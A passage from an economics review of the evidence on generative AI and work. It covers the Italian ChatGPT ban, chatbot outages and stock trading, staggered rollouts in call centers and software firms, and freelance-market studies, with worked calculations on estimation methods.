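Many Italians could get around the ban with a VPN, a service that makes an internet connection appear to come from another country. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that Google searches for VPNs in Italy jumped on the first working day of the ban and fell back over the next three days. The number of people using hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals a user's location, rose by about 9%.

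Because some people evade a ban, its average effect on output is smaller than the effect on those who stop using the tool. If researchers know how many people stopped, they can correct for this as they would in a license lottery, by dividing the change in average output by the change in the share of people using the tool. If a ban cuts that share from 30% to 20% and lowers average output by 1%, the implied loss for each person who stopped is 1% ÷ 0.10 = 10%.

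This calculation assumes that, without the ban, both output and use would have changed as they did in the comparison countries. It also assumes that the ban reduces output only by making people stop using AI. If the 20% who continue each lose 2% of their output because they have to find a VPN and use a slow connection, they account for 0.4 percentage points of the 1% fall. The remaining 0.6 points imply a loss of only 6% for those who stop. Losses among those who continue could matter in practice, because Kreitmeir and Raschky, in the first version of their paper, attributed the brief drop in releases largely to time spent getting around the ban.

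The calculation also assumes that the ban leads nobody to start using ChatGPT, for example out of curiosity, and that the people who stop produce as much on average as everyone else. If they are a tenth of programmers but write a fifth of the code, the implied loss in their output is 1% ÷ 0.20 = 5%. As with a lasting block, the result leaves out people who got around the ban, and they may be the ones AI helps most.

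None of the GitHub studies measures how many programmers stopped using ChatGPT, so none can calculate the loss per person who stopped. If use fell by 40 percentage points, the 6.4% loss in Bonabi and colleagues' study would imply a 16% loss per person who stopped. A fall of 20 points would imply 32%, and a fall of 10 points would imply 64%. A 64% loss is hard to believe for a chatbot that was four months old. So either a large share of Italian programmers had been using ChatGPT and stopped, or the 6.4% includes something other than the effect of losing it.

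Bonabi and colleagues argue that evasion did not distort their results. They re-estimate the effects using only the first week of the ban, when they expect few people to have found a VPN, and get similar figures. But searches for VPNs peaked at the start of that week. They argue more convincingly that evasion would normally make their estimate too small.

Rival tools have a similar effect. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that Italians could still use the chatbots Claude and Bard. Bonabi and colleagues reply that neither had launched in Europe, and Bertomeu and colleagues also date Bard's European launch to July 2023. Copilot was certainly available. To test whether programmers switched to it, Bonabi and colleagues compared projects whose programming languages Copilot fully supported with other projects. Output fell by 5.2% in the fully supported group and by 8.5% in the other. They regard these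 figures as similar and see no evidence of switching. The difference is well within the margin of error, but switching would also produce a smaller drop in the fully supported group.

### Share prices and financial analysts

Investors react to news long before a firm hires or dismisses anyone, so share prices might show how they expect AI to affect profits. Bertomeu and colleagues compared 228 listed Italian firms with 228 firms elsewhere in the European Union and in Britain that were in the same industries and had similar size and profitability. They counted a firm as highly exposed to AI if it was in the information industry or in professional, scientific and technical services. They left out finance because European banking was in turmoil that spring.

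During the ban, exposed Italian firms' shares did about 9% worse than another difference-in-differences comparison predicted. Exposed firms' shares did 4.7 points better than those of other firms outside Italy, but about 4 points worse in Italy. More than half of the 9% therefore comes from exposed firms in other countries doing well, which Italian firms might or might not have matched without the ban.

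The effect is also much too large for a four-week interruption. A company worth 15 times its annual profit earns about 0.6% of its value each month, so losing all of that profit for a month should lower its share price by about 0.6%. Either investors expected a longer ban or further restrictions on AI in Italy, or something unrelated was depressing these shares. Bertomeu and colleagues prefer the first explanation, partly because the shares did not recover in the two months after access returned. That is reasonable, but shares depressed by an unrelated cause would also have failed to recover. They did check that exposed firms' shares had not reacted unusually when the credit rating agency Moody's lowered its outlook for Italy in August 2022.

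The Italian market as a whole did not react significantly. Some firms may have gained because the ban held back their competitors, and younger and smaller firms did lose more than older and larger ones. The 9% is a relative effect, so it can't be used to tell whether AI makes Italian companies more valuable in total. It is even weaker evidence about workers. A firm's shares could fall because a ban stops it from replacing staff with AI, or because its staff become less productive, and these two causes have opposite implications for jobs.

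The researchers also compared financial analysts based in Italy with analysts abroad who forecast earnings for the same Italian companies in the same month. If the ban hurt a company's business, both groups had the same new information. The chance that the Italian group issued at least one forecast for a company in a given month fell by 10.9 percentage points relative to the foreign group.

The published version, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2025), *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, concentrates on this comparison and adds a check on actual AI use. Detection software found less AI-written text in Italian analysts' reports during the ban. The number of forecasts fell more among analysts whose earlier reports had looked more AI-written, and forecasts became less accurate. A coincidence such as an Italian holiday is therefore a less likely explanation, because it should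 not particularly affect analysts who use AI. The study is probably the best evidence from the ban that losing ChatGPT reduced professional output, though detection software makes mistakes and the study covers a small occupation.

### Stock trading during ChatGPT outages

Technical failures have an advantage over the Italian ban because they happen repeatedly. A holiday or bad news might coincide with one outage, but is unlikely to coincide with most of them.

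Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, study how trading on US stock exchanges changed when ChatGPT went down. They found eight major outages during trading hours between February and August 2023, lasting from 18 minutes to four hours, according to Chong's article for the researchers' university, *Generative AI and the stock market*. Trading volume fell by roughly 10% of its average level. The fall did not begin until about 30 minutes into an outage, which suggests that investors were using ChatGPT to digest information rather than to place orders. It was larger for companies that had just released news, and professional investors cut back more than ordinary ones.

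These details are consistent with the outages causing the fall, but its size is surprising. Even if every investor who relied on ChatGPT had stopped trading completely, those investors would have had to account for a tenth of all trading, less than a year after ChatGPT's release. The required share would be smaller if their holding back also reduced trading by the firms that buy from some investors and sell to others. With only eight outages, some of the fall could also be due to chance.

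*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) examines how 21 full ChatGPT outages in 2023 and 2024 affected trading by retail investors, who are individuals trading for themselves. It compares trading in each stock during each five-minute interval of an outage with trading in the same stock and interval on the previous five trading days. Retail trading volume fell by 5.6% and the number of trades by 6.3%. The results hold when days with company news, inflation figures or Federal Reserve meetings are excluded.

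He mainly studies whether ChatGPT makes investors act alike, since millions of people who ask it about the same stock may get similar answers. During outages, stocks moved together less. A single common factor explained 11.4% of the movement in stock prices, compared with 17.0% at the same times on earlier days. He concludes that ChatGPT encourages herding, in which investors buy or sell together and amplify each other's mistakes.

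Both studies find that prices became less volatile during outages, and that individual trades moved prices less. Cheng and colleagues take this to mean that fewer well-informed people were trading, so ChatGPT normally helps prices reflect the facts. The other researcher, He, takes it to mean that fewer people were overreacting in unison. As evidence, He shows that when ChatGPT was working, prices tended to keep falling for several minutes after heavy retail selling and then recover over the next few days, which suggests that the selling had been a mistake. This pattern weakened during outages, but several of the differences are significant only at the 10% level.

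Trading volume is a poor measure of output, because an investor who trades less when ChatGPT is down may be doing a worse job or avoiding a bad decision. The outages do show that within months of ChatGPT's release, a noticeable number of people were using it to help make decisions and did not immediately find a substitute when it went down.

### Four days without AI

The trading records can't show what people do when they lose access to the tool. For *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues asked ten frequent users in South Korea to go without chatbots and similar tools for four working days and keep a diary. Six were students, and the others included a junior software developer and an English teacher.

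Some participants put tasks off until the study was over. Others lowered their standards, for example by sending an English email unchecked, or changed their schedules and worked overtime because everything took longer than expected. The developer admitted they could not catch a bug without AI. But a few found that colleagues gave better help than a chatbot, and participants said they understood their work more clearly when they had reasoned it through themselves.

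This was not a natural experiment, because the participants volunteered, knew when the four days would start and had no comparison group. One of them would not have taken part if a programming assignment had been due that week, so the diaries may understate how disruptive an unexpected loss would be. Results from ten people, most in their early or mid-twenties, can't provide an estimate for office workers in general. The diaries are useful because they suggest possible reasons for a fall in measured output. Workers who lose the same tool might delay a task, do it badly or do it well by working late, and these responses would look quite different in a study of GitHub records.

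### What a sudden loss measures

Economists usually want to compare a world with AI to one that never had it, but a ban or outage takes AI away from people who have already reorganized their work around it. Suppose a programmer needs 10 hours for a job without AI and 8 hours with it. After a year of using AI, the programmer is out of practice and needs 11 hours without it. Output then falls by 27% during an outage (8 ÷ 11 = 0.73), but a programmer who had never had AI would produce only 20% less than one using it (8 ÷ 10 = 0.80). The 27% drop overstates what AI contributes because part of it comes from lost practice.

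Bans and outages can also understate AI's effects. People may keep what they learned from AI after losing access, which is why researchers have also studied outages of a call-center assistant. And if a tool is so new that firms have barely changed how they work, removing it will show little of what it could eventually do. This second problem applies more to Italy's ban in April 2023 than it would to a similar ban today.

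Short interruptions look more harmful than they are when people postpone work until access returns. If an analyst puts off a report until ChatGPT comes back that afternoon, hourly output falls but daily output doesn't. The Italian ban lasted four weeks, long enough to reduce this problem, and Bonabi and colleagues find no significant surge in output afterwards, which would have suggested that people were catching up.

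An outage of one AI tool can understate AI's effect on work if workers can switch to a rival. If ChatGPT raises a worker's output by 8% and the next best chatbot raises it by 7%, someone who can switch immediately loses only about 1% when ChatGPT fails. As rivals improve, the loss from any single outage can shrink toward zero even while AI as a whole becomes more important. Outages that affect several AI tools at once would avoid this problem, but they tend to disable other services too. Oh and colleagues mention an outage at the internet company Cloudflare in November 2025 that took down ChatGPT along with many other services. If a programmer got less done that day, the cause might have been the loss of any of those services.

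These events reveal little about AI's effect on hiring and pay, because both respond too slowly. Suppose an employer would need 5% more staff if AI disappeared for good. It would wait out a two-hour outage, and probably a four-week ban too, because recruiting and training someone can take longer than that and the new employee would be surplus once the tool returned. Italian employers had good reason to expect the ban to end, since OpenAI was negotiating with the regulator within days. The quickest way to make up lost output is for existing staff to work longer, as some of the Korean participants did. Pay changes even more slowly than hiring, because most employers review it about once a year. Unchanged Italian employment in April 2023 would therefore be the expected result whether AI was going to replace many workers or none.

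## Staggered rollouts in call centers and software teams

Companies rarely give a new tool to all their staff at once, because they have to buy licenses and train people. In a staggered rollout, different groups get the tool on different dates, and researchers can use the workers who are still waiting as the comparison group. Suppose 100 call-center agents get an AI assistant in March and another 100 get it in June. The June group's work in April and May shows how the March group would probably have done without the assistant. Both groups do the same job for the same employer, so a faulty product that increases complaints in April affects both. Researchers can also follow the effect for months, much longer than most bans or outages last.

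The comparison still relies on parallel trends. If managers give the tool first to the agents who are improving fastest, those agents would have improved more than the others even without it.

### When early users become the comparison group

Economists usually analyze a staggered rollout with a regression of this form:

$$y_{it} = \alpha_i + \delta_t + \beta \, \text{AI}_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

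yᵢₜ is the output of worker i in month t. αᵢ accounts for permanent differences between workers, and δₜ accounts for anything that affects everyone in the same month. AIᵢₜ is 1 when the worker has the tool and 0 otherwise, so β is the estimated effect of the tool on output.

The problem is that β averages several comparisons, and in some of them the comparison group already has the tool. This does no harm if the tool has the same effect from the first day onward, but it can badly distort the estimate if the effect grows. In this invented example, both groups would have stayed at 100 without the tool:

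| Output | January | February | March |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early group, gets the tool in February | 100 | 105 | 110 |
| Late group, gets the tool in March | 100 | 100 | 105 |

In February the late group doesn't have the tool yet, so comparing the early group with it gives the correct estimate of (105 − 100) − (100 − 100) = 5. In March the late group gets the tool and gains 5, but the early group also gains 5 because the tool's effect on it grows from 5 to 10. Using the early group as the comparison therefore gives an estimate of (105 − 100) − (110 − 105) = 0.

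The regression averages the 5 and the 0 to give 2.5, which is smaller than the true effect on either group in any month. If the early group had reached 120 in March, the regression would have given −2.5, even though the tool helped everyone who had it.

Econometricians have developed several estimators that avoid this mistake. Callaway and Sant'Anna's method compares each group only with workers who don't yet have the tool or never get it, then averages the results. Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess use only observations of workers without the tool to predict what each worker would have produced without it, then subtract that prediction from the worker's actual output. Sun and Abraham estimate a separate effect for each group in each month after it gets the tool, and de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille compare workers whose access has just changed with workers whose access has not.

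None of these methods helps if trends are not parallel. They also require a comparison group without the tool. In the example, everyone has the tool by March, so these methods could estimate only the February effect.

### An early AI assistant in a call center

The best-known study of this kind, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), covers 5,172 customer support agents at a large software company. The agents, most of them in the Philippines, answered technical questions from small American businesses by text chat. An AI assistant suggested replies and linked to the company's technical documents. Agents could send, edit or ignore the suggestions.

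The assistant used an early model from the GPT family, which later powered ChatGPT. Its developer had trained it further on the company's past chats, labeled to show which ones came from the best agents. Most of the rollout took place between the fall of 2020 and the winter of 2021, about two years before ChatGPT came out. The results therefore describe a much weaker model than those available in 2026. The assistant also advised agents instead of answering customers itself.

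The pace of the rollout depended largely on training. Every agent had to attend a three-hour online session, and only two people at the AI developer could teach it. Managers chose when each agent attended, but they tried to split each team across sessions so that customers wouldn't face long waits. The average share of a team with access rose from 5% in October 2020 to about 70% in January 2021.

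Access was still not random. Agents who later got the assistant resolved 2.0 issues per hour before they had it, while those who never got it during the study resolved 1.7. A regression that controls only for month and location gives a 24% gain in issues resolved per hour. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compare each agent with their own earlier work and allow for experience, the gain falls to 15%, or 0.30 issues per hour.

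The flaw in the standard regression does not seem to matter much here, since the newer estimators give similar or somewhat larger effects. This is unsurprising because the effect barely changed after the second month and about two-thirds of the agents never got the assistant, leaving a large comparison group.

Managers' choices are a more serious concern. To reduce their influence, the researchers use the date when an agent's team first got access as an instrument for the agent's own date. This raises the estimated gain from 0.30 to 0.55 issues per hour. The gain in speed stays about the same, but the share of issues that agents resolve also rises significantly. The direction of the effect is therefore more certain than its size. The company had also run a small randomized pilot in August 2020. The researchers could not identify its control group, so they compared the 22 agents who got the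 assistant in the pilot with other colleagues and found gains similar to those in the main study.

Most of the gain came from speed. The average chat shortened by 3.7 minutes, or 8.5%, and agents handled more chats at once. Neither the share of issues resolved nor customer satisfaction changed significantly on average.

### Who gained

Less skilled and less experienced agents resolved about 30% more issues per hour. The gain was 36% for the fifth of agents with the lowest skill scores before the rollout, while the top fifth gained nothing. After two months, new agents with the assistant performed as well as agents without it did after more than six. The best agents' chats got slightly worse, with fewer issues resolved and less satisfied customers, perhaps because these agents accepted adequate suggestions when they could have written something better.

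Luck could account for some of the gain among low scorers, but it is unlikely to explain most of it. An agent who happens to have three bad months before the rollout gets a low score, then recovers with or without AI. By the same logic, the highest scorers should have fallen back, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that output rose in all skill groups after the rollout.

The assistant seems to have helped by passing on what the best agents knew. It shortened chats by about 10% for the most common topics, such as payroll and passwords, which agents already knew how to handle. The reduction was 14% for moderately rare topics and 11% for the rarest, possibly because the model had too few examples of the rarest problems to learn from.

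Agents' messages also became more fluent. The researchers had another AI model rate how easy each agent's English was to understand and how closely it resembled a native American speaker's. Both ratings rose, and more so for agents in the Philippines than in the United States. Since agents often sent the assistant's own sentences, this doesn't show that their English improved. But the messages customers receive may matter more to an employer choosing where to hire.

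Customers became politer and asked to speak to a manager almost 25% less often. Attrition among agents with less than six months in the job was about 10 percentage points lower with the assistant, against a usual rate of 25%. This evidence is weaker than the productivity result because people leave a job only once, so the researchers can't compare an agent with their own past and instead compare agents who had the assistant with equally experienced agents who did not. If managers saved the licenses for people they expected to stay, attrition would have been lower in that group anyway.

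### Working without the assistant

Occasional outages let the researchers test whether agents had learned from the assistant. On September 10, 2020, for example, an engineer crashed the system while testing how much traffic it could take, and the share of chats without suggestions jumped from the usual 30–40% to almost 100%. The researchers knew when each agent had started using the assistant and how the agent had worked before. Studies of public ChatGPT outages usually lack data on who had been using the tool or for how long.

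When the assistant went down after agents had used it for one month, their chats returned to roughly the old length, as would be expected if they had only been copying suggestions. After three months, agents were faster during outages than they had been before the rollout, so they seem to have kept part of their gain. The improvement appeared among agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the start, but not among those who had mostly ignored them.

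Chat times during failures of the AI assistant support the idea that some agents learned from it, but they aren't enough to estimate reliably how much. The estimates are noisy, and on average they imply that chats were 15–25% shorter during failures, compared with 10–15% when the assistant was working. Losing the assistant is unlikely to have made agents faster, so the chats during failures were probably different in some way, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge. Agents who follow suggestions may also learn quickly from any source.

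### Why higher productivity leaves employment open

Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that their study is "not designed to shed light" on what generative AI does to total employment or wages. They had no data on pay or on how many people the company wanted to employ. Even with such data, comparing agents within one company could easily miss the effect on jobs. If the company responded to AI by hiring fewer people, it would do so across the whole call center, including the teams still waiting for the tool.

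As in the earlier software example, the effect on jobs depends partly on how much more customers buy when the price falls. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which the quantity demanded rises when the price falls by 1%. Suppose labor is the only cost, workers become 15% more productive and employers pass the whole saving on to buyers. The price falls to 1 ÷ 1.15 = 0.87 of its old level, a drop of 13%. If the elasticity is ε, buyers want 1.15^ε times as much support, but each worker provides 1.15 times as much, so

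$$\frac{\text{employment after}}{\text{employment before}} = \frac{1.15^{\varepsilon}}{1.15} = 1.15^{\varepsilon - 1}$$

| Elasticity of demand | Change in support provided | Change in employment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | −13% |
| 0.5 | +7% | −7% |
| 1 | +15% | 0% |
| 1.5 | +23% | +7% |

Employment also depends on how much of the saving reaches buyers. If employers keep half of it as profit, the price falls by only 6.5%, and employment falls by about 4% even with an elasticity of 1.5.

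People disagree about which row of the table describes call centers. A LessWrong post, *where will call center workers go*, argues that the number of calls to answer is roughly fixed, which would put the elasticity near 0. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that, in that case, the company they studied could handle the same number of issues with 12% fewer hours of work. But they point out that many people avoid contacting customer service because it is slow and unhelpful, and might use it more if it improved. According to *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* (Rogelberg, 2026), Apollo's Torsten Slok believes companies are already buying more call-center work because AI has made it cheaper.

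### Call-center employment since the study

CMP Research counted about 2.6 million frontline customer-contact workers in the United States in 2025, over 218,000 (nearly 8%) fewer than a year earlier, according to Simple AI's *The Contact Center Workforce Just Hit Its 2034 Forecast, Nine Years Early*. Simple AI sells automation to call centers, so it has an interest in making the decline look dramatic.

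By contrast, call-center employment has grown in the Philippines, where most of the agents in the 2020 rollout worked. Slok cites industry figures in which it rose every year from 2016 to 2025 and nearly doubled, to 2 million. Much of that growth came before ChatGPT. Slok also notes that unemployment there fell from 9% in 2021 to about 5% in July 2026, but 2021 was a pandemic year, so some fall was likely with or without AI.

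AI could have contributed to both trends. If it makes agents in Manila write more like Americans, companies have less reason to pay for agents in the United States. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, argues similarly in Rogelberg's article that countries can trade labor more easily when AI removes language barriers. In that case, some of the growth in the Philippines would be jobs that moved there, and that growth would not show that total demand for support is elastic.

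Surveys and company announcements add little evidence about total employment. eSkill's *AI is overtaking contact centers. What’s left for human agents?* cites a Gartner survey in which 85% of customer service leaders said they were expanding human agents' roles as AI reduced the number of contacts. A company can give its agents more varied work while employing fewer of them. The software company Salesforce cut 4,000 customer service jobs in 2025, but the LessWrong post mentions other firms that dismissed agents and soon rehired them.

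None of these figures is a causal estimate of AI's effect, because they have no comparison group and employers were also moving work abroad and shrinking after the pandemic boom. The American fall of nearly 8% is not evidence that the elasticity is near 0.5, even though the fall is close to the 7% in the second row of the table.

### A software company that ordered twice the output

A more recent test involves programmers using much stronger AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineers' productivity within a year. The company measured productivity in merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues have accepted. It did not limit spending on two AI coding tools, Cursor and Claude Code.

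The company reached its target. Among developers active in a given month, the average number of pull requests rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. To find out how much of the increase was due to AI, the researchers used data on 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. They used the tools' logs to identify when each developer started using AI. For their main estimates they kept the 564 developers with at least three active months, 113 of whom never appeared in the logs.

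This is a staggered design, but a weaker one than in the call center, because developers mostly chose for themselves when to start. Early adopters were already far more productive than their colleagues. He and colleagues therefore compare each developer's output before and after starting, relative to the change among colleagues whose AI use did not change. The answer depends heavily on the method:

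| Method | Estimated effect on monthly pull requests |
| --- | --- |
| Regression with one term for all months after the announcement | +42% |
| Regression with a separate term for every month | +22% |
| Callaway and Sant'Anna's estimator | +18%, not significant |
| Borusyak and colleagues' estimator | +14%, significant only at the 10% level |

The estimate drops from 42% to 22% because the first regression's estimate of the effect of AI adoption includes part of a general rise in output. Everyone's output rose steeply in early 2026, and a single term for the whole period after June 2025 can't account for a rise that came months later. The drop is unrelated to the use of early adopters as the comparison group.

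The estimate drops further, to 18% or 14%, when the comparison group includes only developers who were not yet using AI. By early 2026 few of them were left, and their output was rising too. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate the effect of AI because they attribute the whole shared rise in output to time rather than to AI. There is some support for this, since 36 of the 113 developers who supposedly never used AI had submitted at least one pull request that the company labeled as AI-written. But the pressure to meet the target could also have raised everyone's output.

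The researchers' preferred estimate is a gain of 46%, which combines the initial jump with a further gain that grows with the number of lines of code a developer has written with AI. But developers who write more code for any reason also accumulate more AI-written lines, and He and colleagues accept that this further gain is only a correlation. There is better evidence for a gain of roughly 14–22% when a developer starts using AI, though that is also uncertain.

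### The review bottleneck

More pull requests do not necessarily mean more useful software, especially when managers have made the number of pull requests a target. Developers apparently did not raise the count by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase in pull requests.

The extra code had to pass through review, in which a colleague checks a change before it goes into the product. The company's number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, partly because more people were submitting them. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer had about twice as much to check. As automated reviewers took over much of the work, the share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written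 comment from a human fell from 39% to 21%.

Quality did not obviously suffer. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change, usually a sign that something had gone wrong, did not rise, but this crude measure misses defects that nobody has noticed yet and code that will be hard to maintain. Reviewing remained slow. After the announcement, AI-labeled pull requests took about 20% longer than others of similar size to go from first human review to final decision. The company kept up mainly by sending fewer changes through careful human review, so repairs may later take up some of the time it saved on writing code.

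### From code to finished software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) use the public GitHub records of more than 100,000 developers between 2022 and 2026 to follow the work through to the release of finished software. They study three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; agents that edit code while the developer supervises; and agents that complete a whole task alone.

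The researchers match each adopter with a developer who was similarly active on the same date a year earlier. They don't compare adopters with one another, and they avoid using developers who hadn't yet adopted because by 2025 many who seemed not to use AI were probably using it privately. For the newer agents, matching to the previous year keeps most hidden AI use out of the comparison group. But the estimated effect of AI also includes anything else that changed developers' activity from one year to the next.

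People may also try a new tool when they start a big project, and would have written more code anyway. To check this, Demirer and colleagues apply the same method to two products without AI. Subscribing to GitHub Pro had no clear lasting effect on activity. Activity showed a lasting rise of 23% after people adopted Docker, a tool for packaging software, and Docker may have caused some of that rise. The lasting rise after people adopted supervised agents was 109%, so busy periods can't explain most of it.

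The gains shrink at every step from code to finished product. The table shows the increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a repository is roughly a project.

| Outcome | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | All three generations added together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | about +1,600% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | about +180% |
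| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | about +150% |
| Repositories worked on | +14% | +26% | about +50% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | about +30% |

The last column adds up estimates from different groups of developers in different years, so no single group was observed to write 180% more code because of AI. Its figure for releases excludes agents that work alone, because the researchers could not isolate their contribution. Each figure is also an average of individual percentage changes, so a developer who makes one commit a week counts as much as one who makes a hundred. With supervised agents, the least active quarter of developers gained 217% and the most active quarter 62%, so total code rose by less than the averages suggest. But the percentage gain also shrinks from code to releases within each of the first two columns, which don't add estimates together.

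Demirer and colleagues explain the decline with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, such as reviewing and testing. If the previous stage's output is multiplied by A and human effort stays the same, the next stage's output is multiplied by

$$\left[\theta A^{\rho} + (1-\theta)\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}$$

θ measures how much a stage depends on the previous stage's output, and σ measures how easily that output can replace human effort. The values that best fit the autocomplete results are θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, so extra code is a poor substitute for people's time. With these values, ρ = −3, and even unlimited code could raise the next stage's output by only 59% (0.25 to the power of −1/3 is 1.59).

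Given the 228% increase in lines of code, the model predicts gains of about 30% in commits and 9% in releases, close to the observed 36% and 10%. This match gives the model only limited support, because the researchers chose θ and σ to fit those same results. The pattern could also arise without a shortage of human effort. A developer who writes twice as much code might put twice as many improvements into each release, so counting releases would understate the gain in output. The evidence from the software company, where reviewers were overloaded, makes the bottleneck explanation more convincing.

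The last step is getting people to use the software. New iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. The researchers measured use by the total number of ratings that each month's new apps collected in their first three months, and that total did not grow. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. This before-and-after evidence has no comparison group, but it suggests that many of the extra apps had hardly any users, either because they were poor or because people had no way of discovering them.

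Neither software study measures employment, and their results are consistent with employment rising or falling. If reviewing code limits output, companies may want more experienced programmers to review it and fewer beginners to write simple code. Economists have examined this possibility with payroll data. If demand for software is inelastic, so that people don't want more of it, higher productivity is more likely to reduce employment. The app store data provide some evidence of this, but they exclude software that companies buy or write for their own use, for which demand may be quite different.

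## Freelance markets after ChatGPT

Workplace rollouts show how AI changes the output of people who already have a job, but researchers can use freelance platforms to study whether clients still want to hire. On sites such as Upwork and Freelancer.com, a client posts a job, such as writing ten product descriptions, and freelancers around the world bid for it. Most contracts are short, so a client who finds that ChatGPT can write the descriptions doesn't post the next job, whereas an employer would have to dismiss someone or wait for them to leave. The platforms also record posts, bids, prices and contracts, so researchers can see a change within weeks.

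ChatGPT came out on the same day for almost everyone, so most of these studies use difference-in-differences to compare more exposed occupations with less exposed ones, as del Rio-Chanona and colleagues explain. This method assumes that, without ChatGPT, demand for writing and for video editing, for example, would have changed by the same percentage.

### Contracts and earnings

*The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2023) uses the public work histories of about 92,500 Upwork freelancers from January 2022 to April 2023 to compare those who offered writing, proofreading and copy-editing with those in less affected occupations. After ChatGPT's release, the writers' and editors' new contracts per month fell by 2% and their monthly earnings by 5.2%, relative to the other freelancers.

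The 2% figure is probably much too low. The average freelancer in the sample starts a new contract in 18% of months, so most of the data are zeros. The researchers use a function that behaves like a logarithm for large numbers but also accepts zero, and with so many zeros its results aren't true percentages. The paper also reports that the chance of getting any contract in a month fell by 1.2 percentage points, which Hui and colleagues describe as about a tenth of its usual level. Among those who got work, the number of contracts fell by 4.7%. Together, these declines imply that contracts fell by around 14% (0.90 × 0.953 = 0.86), or 11% if the usual level is 18%.

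The earnings figure has the same problem, and it also depends on the unit of currency. With earnings measured in cents instead of dollars, the same data would have given a fall of about 11% rather than 5%.

Hui and colleagues also found that a good record, on measures such as past contracts, past earnings and success rate, did not protect freelancers. On several measures, the stronger half lost more. In a later Brookings summary, *Is generative AI a job killer?*, the same researchers describe top freelancers as disproportionately affected. This claim is less certain, because many of the differences after ChatGPT's release are not statistically significant. The method would also show the busiest writers as the hardest hit even if every writer lost a tenth of their contracts, because the busiest would lose the most contracts per month.

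### Job posts

Clients' job posts measure demand more directly. In *Who Is AI Replacing?*, Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2024) started from 1.39 million posts on a large, unnamed platform from July 2021 to July 2023 and sorted them by the skills clients asked for. They compared three "automation-prone" types of work with three "manual-intensive" ones. In the eight months after ChatGPT's release, posts for automation-prone work fell by 21% relative to posts for manual-intensive work. The fall was 30% for writing, 21% for software, app and web development, and 10% for engineering.

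The averages behind this estimate, in logarithms of the number of posts per country and week, are:

| Type of work | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Writing | 2.23 | 1.74 | −0.49 |
| Software, app and web development | 3.59 | 3.23 | −0.36 |
| Engineering | 1.10 | 0.86 | −0.24 |
| Data entry (comparison) | 2.08 | 1.84 | −0.24 |
| Video services (comparison) | 1.26 | 1.19 | −0.07 |
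| Audio services (comparison) | 0.63 | 0.56 | −0.07 |

Posts fell for every type of work, but the exposed types fell by 0.36 on average and the others by 0.13, which almost exactly reproduces the 21%.

The results depend heavily on the comparison group, though. Data entry is an odd example of work that AI can't do, and posts for it fell as much as posts for engineering. Relative to data entry alone, posts for writing fell by 22%, software by 11% and engineering not at all. Relative to video and audio, the falls were 34%, 25% and 16%. The first set of figures is too small if AI also reduced demand for data entry, and the second is too large if video was growing for reasons unrelated to AI. Video may well have been, since *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), a report by OpenAI and Upwork, finds that video and animation kept growing relative to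 the rest of Upwork between 2023 and 2025.

Demirci and colleagues also left out social media marketing, search engine optimization and statistical analysis, because their earlier trends were not parallel to those of the comparison group. They report that this made little difference. Two newer estimators give a fall of about 16% instead of 21%. The best evidence that ChatGPT caused the decline is that posts fell more for the types of work that people more often searched for together with ChatGPT on Google.

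### Bids, competition and a possible turning point

A fall in job posts hurts freelancers less if many of them leave too. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI*, tested this with 1.6 million jobs and the bids on them from September 2021 to August 2023. They grouped the jobs into 1,082 small markets by required skills, and compared the 917 markets closest to ChatGPT's abilities with the rest. In the exposed markets, posts fell by about 20%, bids by 15% and the total value of completed contracts by 27% (reported as log changes of 22.1%, 16.8% and 31.5%). Bids fell less than posts, and the average job attracted about 14% more bids.

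The average budget of the remaining jobs can rise even as freelancers face more competition. Among clients who posted both before and after ChatGPT's release, Demirci and colleagues found that budgets for exposed work rose by 5.7% relative to other work. In the published version, Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025) also report that the remaining jobs were more complex. If clients stop posting small, simple jobs, the average budget rises without anyone earning more for the same work.

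Teutloff and colleagues distinguish skills that AI can replace from skills that complement it. Summarizing their results in *Payrolls to Prompts*, Stevens (2026) reports that demand for replaceable skills such as writing and translation fell by 20–50%, while demand for complementary ones such as machine-learning programming held steady or rose. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) reports that demand fell most for short jobs, and that novices lost work even in complementary fields, where experts gained it.

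Qiao, Rui and Xiong (2023), in *AI and Jobs: Has the Inflection Point Arrived?*, also found winners. They followed freelancers on a popular platform from May 2022 to October 2023. After ChatGPT's release translators had less work and lower earnings, but web developers had more of both. To explain this, they use a model of competition in which AI affects freelancers in two ways. In the textbook version, each of n identical freelancers sells

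$$q = \frac{a - c}{n + 1}$$

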